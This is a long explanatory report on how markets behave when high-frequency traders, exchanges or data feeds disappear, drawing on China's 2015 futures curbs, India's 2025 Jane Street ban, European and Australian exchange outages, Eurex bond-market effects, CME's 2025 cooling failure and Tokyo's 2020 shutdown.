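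The fault probably removed more useful activity than harmful activity. It blocked the firms' registered quotes, while traders who wanted to hit outdated quotes could still send orders. A rule against all fast trading would stop those traders too, which could let market makers charge less. In the dealer model, the slow market maker from the earlier example was caught on 25 of every 100 trades and had to charge a half-spread of 2.5 cents. If fast snipers account for 15 of those 25, removing them leaves 10 harmful trades out of 85, and the half-spread can fall to about 1.2 cents. In real markets, trading became cheaper when rain slowed the snipers between Chicago and New York.

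### China's ten-contract limit

China's share market lost more than 40% of its value in the summer of 2015. Regulators suspected that traders were using stock-index futures to push shares down. In August and September, the China Financial Futures Exchange made those futures very hard to trade. *China Plans to Relax Curbs on Stock-Index Futures* (Dong, 2017) describes the three main ways it did this.

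Traders had to deposit 40% of a contract's value, up from 10%. The fee on positions opened and closed the same day rose from 0.015% of the contract's value to 0.23%. The exchange also treated anyone who opened more than ten contracts in a day as trading abnormally, and threatened to punish them.

The rules applied to people as well as programs, but they hurt fast traders most. A market maker who earns one or two basis points on a contract can't pay a fee of 23 basis points, and a firm that relies on thousands of small trades can't survive on ten.

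Trading fell by about 90% on the day the ten-contract limit took effect. In July, the exchange's index futures had been the most active in the world, according to Business Insider's *Maybe China thought no one would notice that it just killed the* (2015). By June 2016, volume in the main contract, which follows the CSI 300 index of large companies, was 0.5% of its level a year earlier.

The new rules came closer to shutting the futures market than to removing its trading programs. But the share market stayed open, and many of its traders had relied on futures to limit their risk. A fund might own 100 million yuan of shares that it expects to do better than the market, and sell 100 million yuan of index futures to protect itself against a general fall. The rules raised the deposit for those futures from 10 million yuan to 40 million, and left the fund with far fewer people to trade with. Without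 the futures, a 10% fall in the market would cost it 10 million yuan, even if it had picked its shares well.

Han and Liang (2017), in *Index Futures Trading Restrictions and Spot Market Quality*, tested whether the damage spread to shares. They compared stocks in the two main indexes with stocks outside them, because the futures directly hedge only the index stocks. Trading quality worsened in the index stocks, particularly after the September rules. They attribute this to funds like the one in the example, which stopped trading shares once they could no longer hedge.

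This comparison helps separate the effects of the futures curbs from those of the government's other emergency measures. According to *Role of Index Futures on China's Stock Markets* (2017), companies that made up nearly 40% of the market's value had their shares suspended, and the state supported the market in several other ways. Measures that affected all shares alike would cancel out in the comparison, but state support focused on the largest companies, whose stocks are in the index, could have hidden some of the damage from the curbs.

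Han and Liang also point out that if funds used index futures to hedge shares outside the indexes as well, the curbs would have affected the comparison group. The estimated damage would then probably be too small.

The authorities found no evidence that futures had made the crash worse. In January 2017, about 16 months after the harshest limits began, Dong reported that the exchange was about to lower the deposits and fees and allow larger trades.

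### India's order against Jane Street

On 4 July 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) barred Jane Street, a very large US trading firm, from India's markets and froze $567 million of its money, Business Recorder reported. SEBI alleged that the firm had used its positions in derivatives to manipulate share indexes. Jane Street told its staff that the trades were "basic index arbitrage". According to Fortune (2025), SEBI calculated that the firm had gained about 365 billion rupees ($4.3 billion) from Indian trading between January 2023 and March 2025.

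Much of the reporting on the ban's effects concerned index options, contracts whose payout depends on the level of a share index. Many last only a week, and trading is busiest on the day they expire. Business Standard compared the first weekly expiry day after the ban with the last one before it. *Jane Street effect* (Thapliyal, 2025) compared that first day with that year's average expiry day, and Reuters (2025) looked again a week later. BSE is the smaller of India's two main exchanges.

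| Day | Compared with | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July, National Stock Exchange | 3 July | Value of the shares the options cover | −21% |
| 10 July, National Stock Exchange | Average expiry day in 2025 | Price paid for the options | nearly −40% |
| 17 July, National Stock Exchange | 3 July | Price paid for the options | nearly −36% |
| 17 July, BSE | 3 July | Price paid for the options | −36% |

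The two measures don't always move together. An option that covers 1.5 million rupees of shares might cost 3,000 rupees. If the market becomes calmer and the option's price halves, the total paid for options halves even if people trade just as many. Thapliyal noted that volatility was low on 10 July, so part of the 40% fall probably had nothing to do with Jane Street.

SEBI had also been tightening the rules for everyone. According to FIA, in late 2024 SEBI nearly tripled the minimum size of an index contract to 1.5 million rupees, limited each exchange to one weekly index option and made buyers pay in full upfront. Angel One, a large broker, had 22% fewer orders in the first quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. Bloomberg's *Jane Street’s India Revenue Shrank Before SEBI Trading Ban* (2025) put Jane Street's Indian revenue at roughly $500 million for the first half of 2025, compared with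 $2.3 billion for all of 2024.

The comparisons with 3 July are therefore a better guide to the ban's effect, because the 2024 rules were already in place by then. They are still uncertain. Geojit's *Impact of Jane Street saga on volumes*, a broker's note, reported that volumes were already down in the first days of July after further rule changes. Two or three expiry days are also a very small sample for a market whose turnover depends so much on the news.

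All of these figures measure turnover, which, as in Frankfurt, is a poor guide to the cost of trading. If spreads in Indian options stayed the same, most of the lost turnover may have been other professional firms trading with Jane Street. If spreads widened sharply, ordinary investors paid more to trade because of the ban.

The ban's cost also depends on whether Jane Street manipulated the market, as SEBI alleges. If it did, the ban spared other traders losses that should be subtracted from the cost. If it didn't, India lost a legitimate arbitrage firm and gained nothing in return. In September 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (Kochuveedan, 2026) reported the firm's argument that earlier reviews had cleared it. The appeal tribunal was still hearing the case in October, when SEBI argued that Jane Street had enough documents and should explain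 its trades (Business Standard, *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*, 2026).

### Who filled the gap

In the two technical failures, the traders who were still connected kept the market going, but trading cost more. *Does Speed Matter?* (Clapham, Haferkorn and Zimmermann, 2020) offers some evidence on who these traders might be. It found that high-frequency traders, other algorithms and people all respond after a large order uses up much of the order book. But during the Euronext fault, the remaining traders did not make up for the missing market makers. The quantity on offer stayed low until the exchange fixed the connection, then rose quickly as the market makers came back.

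India had plenty of firms that could have replaced Jane Street. Business Standard reported that high-frequency traders account for as much as 60% of derivatives turnover. Geojit says the number of contracts traded rose to 120 million during an earlier week when Jane Street was absent. It takes this as a sign that other fast firms probably stepped in. After the ban, traders told Business Recorder they expected larger investors to step in too.

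Two weeks later the gap was still there, at least in money spent on options. When Knight Capital failed, its rivals took over its customers' orders the same day, but they had no reason to think they would fail next. After a ban for misconduct, rivals with similar strategies have to wonder whether the regulator will object to theirs too. The head of derivatives trading at an Indian broker told Fortune he expected other high-frequency firms to "sit back a little".

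In China, no other traders could take over from the fast traders, because the ten-contract limit applied to them too. They would also have had to charge wider spreads to recover the exchange's higher fee.

### From one lost morning to a lasting absence

The extra cost from the Euronext morning, multiplied by the number of trading hours in a year, would not be a reliable estimate of the cost of a year-long outage. The fault lasted only 80 minutes, and the market makers kept their staff, money and programs, so they started quoting again as soon as the connection worked. Investors who were not in a hurry could wait until later in the morning. Both failures also occurred at the start of the day, when traders are still working out the effect of the overnight news, so the cost at midday might have been different.

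When fast traders are absent for longer, wider spreads make it more profitable to offer quotes, which gives new firms a reason to enter. Existing firms also have time to buy equipment and hire people. But funds that can't hedge close their strategies, brokers stop offering a service that few customers use, and investors who could put off a trade for an hour eventually have to make it.

Suppose two markets lose their fast traders and look the same on the first morning, with spreads up 20% in both. In one, new firms enter and halve the remaining increase each month, so after six months spreads are about 0.3% wider than before the loss. In the other, replacements can't enter, and a tenth of the remaining users stop trading each month. After six months nearly half of the users have gone, and their losses don't appear in the spread because they no longer trade.

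China's futures market looks more like the second case. It kept about a tenth of its volume on the first day of the ten-contract limit, but only about 0.5% the following June. It also became less useful to other people. *Role of Index Futures on China's Stock Markets* estimates that, from 2010 to 2015, about 67% of new information about the value of the main index showed up first in futures prices. That lead had weakened by the end of 2015. Other evidence suggests that futures responded more strongly to news shortly after the curbs and became a much weaker guide to share prices only over the following years, as trading stayed thin.

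## Exchange outages and the markets that depend on them

Shares in most large European companies trade in several places. The exchange where a company is listed handles roughly 40% to 60% of the trading in open order books, and a few rival venues handle the rest. When the listing exchange breaks down, trading in these shares almost stops, even though the rivals stay open and trading could move to them at a slightly higher cost.

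### Three failures in 2020

On 1 July 2020, a software fault delayed the opening of Germany's Xetra by 2 hours and 42 minutes, according to Degryse, Hagströmer and Landsberg (2025) in *Market Fragmentation*. A fault with the same origin had stopped Xetra for about four hours on 14 April. Trading in Austrian shares also stopped on both days, because Vienna's exchange runs on the same software.

Euronext failed for nearly two and a half hours on 19 October. The fault halted share trading in five countries and disrupted the auction that sets the day's closing prices. Carole Comerton-Forde and Zhuo Zhong, cited by Degryse and colleagues, found that quoted spreads in the affected shares widened by 260%.

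On 16 November, the main Australian exchange, ASX, halted trading less than half an hour after it opened and stayed shut for the rest of the day. Tokyo's exchange had lost a full day six weeks earlier. ASX's smaller rival, Chi-X, stayed open. But in a report quoted by Degryse and colleagues, the Australian regulator, ASIC, found that brokers could not keep serving their clients during such outages. Their systems depended on the failed exchange, and they had made few arrangements for sending orders to the other one. Brokers can remove that dependence only by reconfiguring their systems overnight, which is too slow to help on the day.

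Degryse and colleagues studied 12 failures at five European listing exchanges between 2018 and 2024, including those at Xetra and Euronext in 2020. The median failure lasted about three hours. The researchers combined the order books of each listing exchange and its four largest rivals, and compared the affected shares with similar ones whose exchanges were working. The table shows averages across all 12 failures.

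| Affected shares | Normally | During the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted spread | 13 basis points | 146 basis points |
| Further gap in prices from buying and selling €10,000 | 9 basis points | 108 basis points |
| Spread in completed trades | 11 basis points | 24 basis points |
| Total value traded in those hours | €12.3 billion | €0.5 billion |

Someone who bought €1,000 of shares at the best price and immediately sold them would lose €1.30 on a normal day and €14.60 during an outage. The gap between buying and selling prices rose much less in completed trades, probably because most people who faced the worst prices chose not to trade. An estimate based only on completed trades would miss the cost of the trades that didn't happen.

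Total trading in these shares was €20.7 billion on outage days, compared with €25.4 billion normally. Traders therefore made up roughly three fifths of the missed trading later the same day, and postponed or abandoned the rest. Spreads were still about 65% wider than usual in the first 20 minutes after reopening, and took around two hours to return almost to normal.

When Euronext's market makers lost their connections in May 2023 but the exchange stayed open, the spread between the best buy and sell prices rose by only 14%. On these figures, losing the main exchange disrupts trading far more than losing many of the programs that quote on it.

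### Why the open venues stay empty

A rival venue is useful only if other traders go there too. When the main exchange closes, traders have no agreed alternative, so a buyer may move to one venue while the sellers move to another or wait for the exchange to reopen.

Uncertainty about where to trade does not appear to be the whole problem. If it were, shares with one large rival venue should cope better, because traders could all guess where to go. In the Euronext failure, Comerton-Forde and Zhong found less damage in shares whose other trading was concentrated on fewer venues. But across the 12 failures, quoted spreads widened by about a third more in shares where a single rival normally handled at least 22% of trading than in other affected shares.

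Another obstacle is technical, since European brokers do not have to connect to every venue. Many use smart order routers, which compare prices across venues and split an order among them. When a share is often traded this way, many of the brokers trading it are already connected to other venues, so it should be better protected from an outage.

Degryse and colleagues found the opposite. They estimated routing in each share by counting trades in the same direction on different venues within 10 milliseconds of each other. During outages, quoted spreads rose to about 4 times their usual level in the fifth of shares with the least routing and about 39 times in the fifth with the most.

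The likely reason is that the routers rely on the main exchange. A carefully written program stops when one of its inputs disappears, because trading on missing data can be very expensive. When a router stops for this reason, it can't move orders elsewhere. However, heavily routed shares may also differ in other ways, and the spread in completed trades rose by similar amounts in all but the least-routed group.

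Some alternative venues also have to stop when the main exchange goes down, because they are designed to use its prices. Dark pools, which hide orders until they trade, often match buyers and sellers at the midpoint of those prices.

Buyers and sellers who negotiate large trades privately can choose their own price, so they don't need a reference price. Before the outages, these trades averaged about €263,000 a minute across the affected shares. They fell to zero for the middle three fifths of the outage. No rule forced these traders to stop, so many must have decided to wait. They may have been unsure what the shares were worth, or whether the exchange would later cancel their earlier orders. Most outages end within hours, so waiting usually does little harm.

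Uncertainty about prices seems to matter a great deal. In seven of the 12 cases, the exchange failed before its opening auction, which normally turns overnight news into a price. Quoted spreads then rose to about 22 times their usual level, relative to the comparison shares. When the exchange failed later in the day, traders had a recent price to work from, and spreads rose to about 4.5 times their usual level.

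### Outages that did little harm

When the New York Stock Exchange failed in July 2015, the spread in completed trades rose by only 17%, compared with 110% in the European outages. An outage that month at Direct Edge, a US exchange with no listings of its own, had no significant effect on trading costs.

American rules require an exchange to send an order elsewhere if another exchange is offering a better price, so orders move between exchanges all day. In Europe, brokers have to set up their own connections to each exchange. Degryse and colleagues cite a finding that 21% of European orders for immediate trading get a worse price than the best one available, so many brokers evidently don't reach every venue even on a normal day. The American fallback was already in regular use when the New York exchange failed, which may be why it worked so much better than Europe's.

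Losing a smaller venue can make trading cheaper. When Chi-X failed for a few hours in Australia in June 2014, leaving ASX as the only exchange, spreads shrank by 28%. One explanation is that a market maker who quotes on two exchanges can lose money on both from the same piece of news. However, Chi-X could not replace ASX when ASX failed in 2020.

### When the bond futures stopped

The faults that stopped Xetra on 14 April and 1 July 2020 also stopped Eurex, a futures exchange with the same owner. Eurex's products include bond futures, which are contracts to buy or sell a government bond at a set price on a set date. The bonds themselves trade on other electronic platforms and directly between banks and their customers, and those systems were working normally.

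In *Outages in sovereign bond markets*, a European Central Bank working paper, Kerssenfischer and Helmus used the two failures to find out how much the bond market depended on the futures. They compared each outage with the same hours one week earlier and one week later.

One market they studied was MTS, a platform where dealers, mostly large banks, post prices at which they will trade immediately. Eurex stopped at 9:25 a.m. on 14 April. About three minutes later, almost all quotes for the ten-year bonds most closely tied to the futures had vanished. They began to reappear at 2:06 p.m., six minutes after Eurex restarted. On 1 July, most quotes appeared 12 minutes after the restart.

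Across all maturities, German quotes disappeared almost completely, and French and Spanish quotes fell nearly as much. Italian bonds, which trade mainly on MTS, were least affected, but the quantity on offer still fell by more than half.

Price screens failed in a less obvious way. Bloomberg, Refinitiv and the broker TP ICAP each publish estimates of current bond prices, and all three rely on futures prices to make them. When Eurex stopped, the estimates almost stopped updating, so a trader who normally checked one source against another lost all three at once.

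The dealers withdrew mainly because they could not hedge. A dealer that buys €10 million of ten-year German bonds from an insurance company normally sells futures at once to offset the risk of the bonds losing value. Without futures, a 5-basis-point rise in yields would cut the bonds' value by about 0.5%, and the dealer would lose about €50,000. It can avoid that risk by refusing to buy the bonds.

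Only dealers may trade on MTS, so high-frequency traders can't be the reason quotes went missing there. The two faults stopped trading in German shares and share-index futures as well as bond futures, but the bond futures were the dealers' most direct hedge.

### Who paid for the missing futures

With the dealers gone, more of the remaining trades took place directly between their customers, such as funds and companies, often at poor prices. German bonds with similar maturities normally have similar yields, so Kerssenfischer and Helmus measured how poor the prices were by drawing a smooth curve through the yields in each period and calculating how far individual trades lay from it. The table gives the typical distance, with larger distances weighted more heavily.

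| Date in 2020 | Eurex | Typical pricing error |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Open | 1.3 basis points |
| 14 April | Stopped | 4.6 basis points |
| 21 April | Open | 1.4 basis points |
| 24 June | Open | 1.7 basis points |
| 1 July | Stopped | 6.2 basis points |
| 8 July | Open | 1.0 basis points |

On €1 million of five-year bonds, an error of 6.2 basis points in the yield amounts to about €3,100. Errors in March 2020, at the worst of the pandemic panic, were similar or smaller. In the hourly figures, the errors jumped as soon as Eurex stopped trading and fell back to normal once it resumed, so general nervousness on those two days is an unlikely cause.

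Dealers' trades with one another stayed close to fair prices. Most of the mispricing was in trades between customers, and small trades were the worst affected. This suggests that dealers could work out a fair price without futures but could not safely hold the bonds, while many customers had relied on futures to price them.

Households were the only group that consistently lost money both when they bought and when they sold. They traded on ordinary stock exchanges, where activity did not fall, probably because few of them knew that Eurex was down. When they sold, the yield was about 5.6 basis points further above its fair level than usual, so they received a lower price. A household selling €10,000 of five-year bonds would lose about €28 more than usual. Households made few of the trades, so their total loss was small.

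The Eurex failure also led the Dutch government to postpone three bond auctions from 14 April to the next day. Eurex has no futures on Dutch bonds, and two of the three issues would mature in less than a year, which none of its bond futures cover. The treasury could still have held the auctions, but banks would have had to bid without the prices they normally relied on.

### A dependence that runs one way

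Kerssenfischer and Helmus used five failures of bond-trading platforms to test whether futures markets depend on bond markets as well as the reverse. Some economic models assume they do, because arbitrage programs need both markets. MTS opened more than two and a half hours late on 12 January 2010, with almost no effect on Eurex. Brokertec, the main electronic platform for US government bonds, failed for about two hours on 11 January 2019, and the depth of US bond futures did not fall.

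The largest effect on Eurex came on 17 April 2015, when traders around the world lost access to their Bloomberg terminals. Futures trading slowed, but estimated spreads rose by only a small fraction of their normal variation.

The comparison is a little uneven because Eurex is the only exchange for its bond futures, while each bond platform that failed was one of many. No fault has ever stopped the entire bond market. Still, when MTS apparently failed in July 2019, there was little sign of wider damage, even in Italian bonds.

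Trading volumes would not have revealed this dependence. French and Italian bond futures trade about as much as the bonds themselves, while Spanish futures trade only about 1% as much as Spanish bonds. Yet Spanish quotes on MTS almost vanished when Eurex stopped. Dealers in Spanish bonds may have been using German or Italian futures to set prices and hedge.

The dependence also did not extend across the Atlantic. When the Chicago exchange CME failed for about three hours in February 2019, Eurex bond futures hardly changed, even though news in US bond prices reaches Europe almost immediately. US bond futures were similarly unaffected when Eurex failed in 2020.

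CME's 2019 outage happened before dawn in Frankfurt, so it is a fairly weak test of whether US outages affect European futures. CME's much longer outage in November 2025 lasted into the European day and would be a better test. However, six US outages in 2006 and 2007 also had no systematic effect on European futures.

When trading stops in Chicago, market makers in Frankfurt lose a useful price, but so do the traders who use that price to trade against their outdated quotes. These two effects may partly cancel out. Rain between Chicago and New York made share trading cheaper through the second effect, by disrupting the microwave links that fast traders relied on to reach outdated quotes first.

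### The missing sterling price

Shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound fell about 9% against the dollar within minutes, then recovered much of the loss. Most currency trading takes place on many platforms and directly between banks and their customers, but sterling futures trade on CME, where the early part of the fall triggered an automatic pause.

Many programs that quote currencies on other platforms use the futures price as a guide. When that price disappeared, some of them stopped quoting, and the pound fell much further in the markets that were still open. A group of central bank officials investigated for the Bank for International Settlements and found no single cause. They pointed to the quiet hour and to heavy selling by firms hedging currency options, and judged that the futures pause had probably contributed to the loss of buyers.

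CME's five-second pause in May 2010 stopped all selling of the share-index futures, because they traded nowhere else. In 2016, people could still sell pounds on other platforms while the futures market was paused. The 2016 pause removed information from those platforms without stopping the selling.

### Two disruptions in autumn 2026

Traders normally protect themselves against missing data by receiving two copies of it. Nasdaq sends its US share prices through a main feed, "A", and a duplicate, "B". On 15 October 2026, a network fault at its data centre in Carteret, New Jersey, caused gaps in both. Just before 11:28 a.m., Nasdaq issued an alert covering all three of its US share markets and told customers to switch to feeds from Chicago (KSL, *Nasdaq reports network disruption, US equities data feeds impacted*).

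The duplicate feed could protect customers against a fault in the other, but both came from the same building. The Chicago feeds were a more independent backup, though probably a slower one for firms in New Jersey. Light takes about six milliseconds to travel through fibre between the two places, a delay that hardly matters to a pension fund but could leave a market maker's quotes badly out of date. In the London races, the winner usually led by 5 to 10 microseconds.

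Nasdaq announced at 2:25 p.m., about three hours after the alert, that the data feeds were back to normal, and a spokesperson said trading was unaffected, according to 鲍 in *纳斯达克：新泽西设施网络故障致数据馈送中断，当日已恢复正常*. But an exchange can match orders normally while firms with patchy data offer less to trade, so ruling out a cost to investors would require figures for spreads and depth.

The failure at Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) on 25 November 2026 affected trading as well as data. Pingoru, a service that tracks outages, reproduces ICE's 2:11 a.m. (London time) notice, headed "Technical Issue - Certain Markets Closed", on its page *Intercontinental Exchange* (2026). ICE said its trading platform was still having problems, which affected both futures and contracts that firms trade directly with one another. It asked customers to check that their records of all orders and trades were accurate and complete.

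A firm that doesn't know whether its last order went through can't safely use another market. Suppose it tried to hedge its oil by sending an order to sell 100 futures just before the exchange's platform failed, and it received no reply. If it assumes the order failed and sells 100 similar contracts elsewhere, it may later find that it has sold 200. If it assumes the order succeeded and does nothing, its oil may still be unhedged. Until the exchange confirms what happened, waiting may be safer than trading elsewhere, even if another market is working normally.

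## Backups, human traders and restarts

An exchange can have a complete backup trading system and still stay shut for most of a day. Someone has to decide to use the backup, the switch has to work, and brokers' records have to match the exchange's when trading resumes. Traders who look for another venue during the outage usually find too few people there to trade with, so they depend on how well the exchange manages the recovery.

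### CME's night without a market

CME runs its markets from a data centre in Aurora, Illinois, about 50 miles from Chicago. It sold the building to CyrusOne in 2016 and rents space in it. In late November 2025, staff and contractors there did not properly drain the cooling towers before freezing weather, according to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). The cooling system became overloaded. CME said the first repair attempts made the problem worse, and several chillers failed.

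CME was told of problems at the data center more than 16 hours before it notified customers that it had halted its futures and options markets. Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025) reported that CyrusOne first alerted clients, including CME, at 4:19 a.m. Chicago time on 27 November, Thanksgiving Day. CME e-mailed its customers about the halt at 8:41 p.m. By then the temperature inside the data center had passed 38°C, according to *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025).

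CME had a backup site near New York. It chose not to move there because the information it had suggested the stoppage would be short, and it kept telling customers to expect a fix in the "near term". Futures trading resumed at 7:30 the next morning, nearly 10 hours and 50 minutes after the e-mail.

Moving to the backup site would also have caused problems for some traders. CME Group's *Disaster Recovery Scenarios* explains that the company redirects its network itself, so customers don't have to change their settings. But many fast traders keep their computers inside the Aurora building. If the whole building is out of use, those firms have to reach New York by another route, and their programs receive prices after a different delay. A market maker whose programs depend on microsecond timing may prefer to wait for Aurora to reopen.

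### When to stop waiting

CME's choice may have been reasonable at the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers give a repair a 90% chance of taking an hour or less and a 10% chance of taking ten hours. Moving to the backup closes the market for three hours and causes other disruption as harmful as two more hours of closure.

| Plan | Cost if the repair takes one hour | Cost if it takes ten | Average cost |
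|---|---|---|---|
| Move at once | 5 hours | 5 hours | 5.0 hours |
| Wait until the repair is finished | 1 hour | 10 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Wait one hour, then move | 1 hour | 6 hours | 1.5 hours |

The exchange should wait rather than move at once unless the chance of the long repair is above 44%. But if an hour passes without a repair, only the long repair is left, and the exchange should move. In practice, engineers rarely know this much. If they keep forecasting that the fix is an hour away, waiting looks best every time the managers ask, and the exchange can lose the whole night even though each decision was sensible. The exchange can avoid this by setting a deadline beforehand.

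The company that decides also bears only part of the harm. CME lost its fees for those hours, but CME Group's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* describes the effect on its business as "limited and not material". CME's customers could not close positions or hedge overnight, and many had month-end adjustments to make. An exchange that weighs only its own losses will tend to wait too long.

### What brokers and currency dealers did

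*CME to Resume Trading, but the Outage Left Brokers 'Flying Blind'* (Chepkova, 2025) reported that some brokers who normally take their prices from CME quoted clients from internal models instead. Others stopped offering certain products. Reuters' *Global futures reopen after exchange operator CME suffers multi-hour disruption* (2025) reported that many brokers were reluctant to trade without live prices. A fund manager told Doherty and colleagues that US government bonds, which still traded elsewhere, were harder to trade in large amounts and had wider spreads.

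The effect on currencies is disputed. Trading volume in CME's currency futures is only about 2% of that in currencies themselves, but the outage also closed EBS, a large currency-trading platform that CME owns. *CME outage sparks FX soul search* (2026) reports that spreads in currencies with active futures grew to two to four times their normal width, and to as much as 124 times for some non-bank dealers. A spread that usually costs €50 on a €1 million trade would cost €100 to €200 after the ordinary increase and €6,200 after the extreme one.

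Lambert (2025), in *The Last Look…*, gives a much calmer account. Dealers told him they had prepared for such failures and quickly switched their pricing to other sources. He found trouble mainly at a couple of newer market makers and at firms serving private customers, some of which stopped trading. Trading that would have gone to EBS seems to have spread over three or four other platforms.

Both accounts can be right, because a dealer who doubles the spread is still quoting. Dealers also have a reason to say they coped, so the measured spreads deserve more weight. Still, the better-prepared firms kept trading, while bond dealers mostly stopped during the 2020 Eurex outages. The failure also happened on a quiet day after a US holiday, and would probably have tested those preparations much harder during a market panic.

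### After the outage

CyrusOne installed additional backup cooling within days. It also rewrote its cold-weather procedures, put more engineers on site and increased training. These measures make another cooling failure less likely, but they don't settle how long CME should wait before it moves its markets. There were also concerns beyond cooling. WatersTechnology's *CME's Duffy addresses outages as exchanges push toward 24/7 trading* (2026) lists two further major CME outages, on 27 January and 25 February 2026.

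CME does rehearse using the backup. On Saturday 24 October 2026, it opened its backup trading system for three hours in an industry-wide test, as CME Group (2026) had announced to trading firms. The exercise for clearing firms simulated the loss of the Aurora data centre. The industry has held such tests for many years, so this one was not a response to the outage. All live markets were closed, so firms could check their connections without risk, but they could not practise moving in the middle of a trading day, with orders outstanding and managers still hoping for a quick repair.

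A backup that takes turns with the main system gets a more realistic test, because customers have already used it for ordinary work. CME Group (2026) tells clearing firms that some applications rotate production between regions, while others have a primary site and a standby backup. Orders moved easily between US exchanges during the New York failure of 2015, probably because customers were already using the other exchanges.

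Rotation is harder for the trading system itself, because traders pay to put their computers next to it. Insurance Journal's *CME Data Center Bolsters Backup Cooling After 10-Hour Outage* (2025) notes that building the same equipment elsewhere takes time and money. Each firm would need a second set of machines, and firms would compete again to be close to the exchange at the second site.

### Tokyo repaired its system and stayed shut

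The Tokyo Stock Exchange had the opposite problem on 1 October 2020, when its backup did not take over at once as intended. The *Investigation Report* (2020), written by outside directors of the exchange's parent company, Japan Exchange Group, describes the day almost minute by minute.

At 7:04 a.m. a memory card failed in one of two shared storage devices. The second device was supposed to take over if the first stopped sending regular signals. But the failing device first sent a failure message, which prevented the takeover under the exchange's settings. Fujitsu, which built and maintained the system, had wrongly written in its manual that the takeover would still happen. Before launch, Fujitsu and the exchange had tested the system's response to a loss of regular signals, but not to a failure message.

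The exchange began accepting orders at 8:00 as usual. At 8:36 it announced that it would not open the market, then found that it could not carry out the decision. Its normal controls for halting trading and the emergency control meant for when they failed all needed files on the failed storage. At 8:54 staff cut the network connection to brokers instead.

The connection was down, but the matching program was still running. At 9:00 it started matching the orders it had already received, and for about a minute the exchange published the resulting trades, which it later declared invalid.

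Engineers forced the switch to the second storage device at 9:26, 26 minutes after the scheduled opening. But the market stayed closed all day, because both ways of reopening it would have left the exchange and its brokers with conflicting records.

| | Reconnect without restarting | Restart, then reconnect |
|---|---|---|
| The exchange's records | Include the morning's orders and the invalid trades | Contain none of the morning's orders |
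| Brokers' systems | Receive reports of the invalid trades | Still show the morning's orders as sent |
| Starting prices | Already moved by the invalid trades | Back to their values that morning |

The exchange preferred a restart, but many brokers could not handle one. Suppose a customer had ordered 100 shares at 1,000 yen each. The broker's system had set aside 100,000 yen and marked the order as sent, and it would not resend the order until the exchange reported that the original had expired. After a restart, the exchange would have no record of the original order and so could not report its expiry.

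The exchange asked brokers whether they could send their orders again. Those who said yes handled only about 38% of trading by value, below the 50% that the contingency plan required, and all of them were foreign firms. The online brokers that served most private investors said no. A supplier of software to many smaller brokers had never tested the procedure and didn't know. The exchange had never practised reopening after such a restart either, even on its test system. At 11:45 it announced that the market would stay closed until the next day.

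The exchange could have let foreign firms and their clients, many of them probably high-frequency traders, keep trading. But then a Japanese saver who had placed an order at 8:15 would have watched prices move without being able to trade. The exchange stopped trading for everyone partly because it did not want the loss to fall on one group.

The directors judged the decisions of that morning reasonable but criticised the lack of preparation. They put most of the blame for the technical fault on Fujitsu. Their position gave them some reason to be lenient with the exchange, but their account includes plenty of criticism of it. They argued that its slogan, "Never Stop", had led staff to treat taking orders at 8:00 as an absolute duty. After an earlier failure, in 2012, brokers had also asked the exchange to accept orders during halts. This time, accepting orders from 8:00 made reopening much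 harder, because the exchange then had to reconcile them.

The regulator took a harsher view and ordered improvements, and the exchange's chief executive resigned. According to Tokyo Stock Exchange's *Council for Recurrence Prevention Measures* (2020), the exchange set out to build an emergency halt that did not depend on the shared storage, write rules for reopening on the same day, and hold drills with brokers. Under an interim plan reported by Jiji Press, the exchange would aim to resume trading as late as 2:45 p.m., fifteen minutes before the close, if it could accept orders by 2:30.

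### Reopening is a separate task

When Euronext failed later that month, it reopened the same day, but the trouble returned at the closing auction, which sets the price that many funds use to value their holdings. A restarted system may handle ordinary trading well and still fail at a job it does only once a day.

A backup can also cause a failure by staying on. On 24 January 2023, the New York Stock Exchange started the day without having properly shut down its backup system in Chicago, because of what it later called a manual error. The main system behaved as if trading had already begun and skipped the opening auction in more than 250 stocks. Without the auction's single price, orders traded one by one against whatever was in the book, and share prices swung wildly, even for large companies such as Walmart and McDonald's. The exchange then had to cancel thousands of trades.

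The New York exchange's main computers were working properly that morning. The danger arose because one system had the market marked as open while another had it marked as closed. Every backup adds some risk of this kind, so an exchange needs a reliable way to turn the backup off as well as on.

Users also have to believe that a restart has worked. When CME's markets came back in November 2025, some market makers waited to trade until they were sure the problem was fixed. If CME had failed again within the hour, a firm that had just bought futures might have been unable to sell them. Similar caution may help explain why spreads recovered slowly after the European outages.

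### Can people take over?

In April 2014, a technical problem stopped electronic trading in some of CME's agricultural contracts, and traders went back to the floor. They could do that because the floor was still open and staffed. CME closed most of its futures pits the following year. By 2025, 93% of its volume went through its electronic platform, and the rest included large trades that firms negotiated privately.

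By a rough estimate, it would take about 5,500 people to replace the platform. CME's volume averaged about 26.3 million contracts a day in October 2025. If an average trade covers ten contracts, that is about 2.6 million trades a day. One person handling a trade every 30 seconds for eight hours could complete 960, so the trades would need about 2,700 people on each side. However, much of the volume consists of fast programs trading with one another, and would disappear without them.

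A crowd of 5,500 traders is conceivable, since Chicago's pits once employed thousands, but they would be hard to find at 8:41 on a holiday evening. They would also need training, a place to trade, and systems for recording their trades. An exchange might rebuild a floor within months or years if its programs were gone for good, but not during an outage. Even in May 2010, the firms that fell back on trading by hand could not keep up.

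The New York Stock Exchange closed its floor on 23 March 2020 because of the pandemic and continued trading electronically, which provided a test of what human traders still contribute. *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) compares stocks that lost their floor traders with similar stocks that had never relied on them. The comparison was necessary because the pandemic had already made spreads extremely wide.

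In the stocks that lost the floor, spreads widened and prices strayed further from fair value than in the comparison stocks. To find out why, the researchers also studied two partial reopenings. Some floor brokers returned in late May, and some of the exchange's designated market makers, who oversee the auctions in particular stocks, returned in June. The researchers concluded that people who meet in person pass on valuable information that the algorithms lack.

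This is good evidence that human traders were still useful in a market that programs dominated. A floor broker may know that a large seller is nearly finished, or that a buyer is willing to wait for the close. The market makers kept working remotely with their programs in March, so part of what the market lost was probably the contact between people rather than the people themselves.

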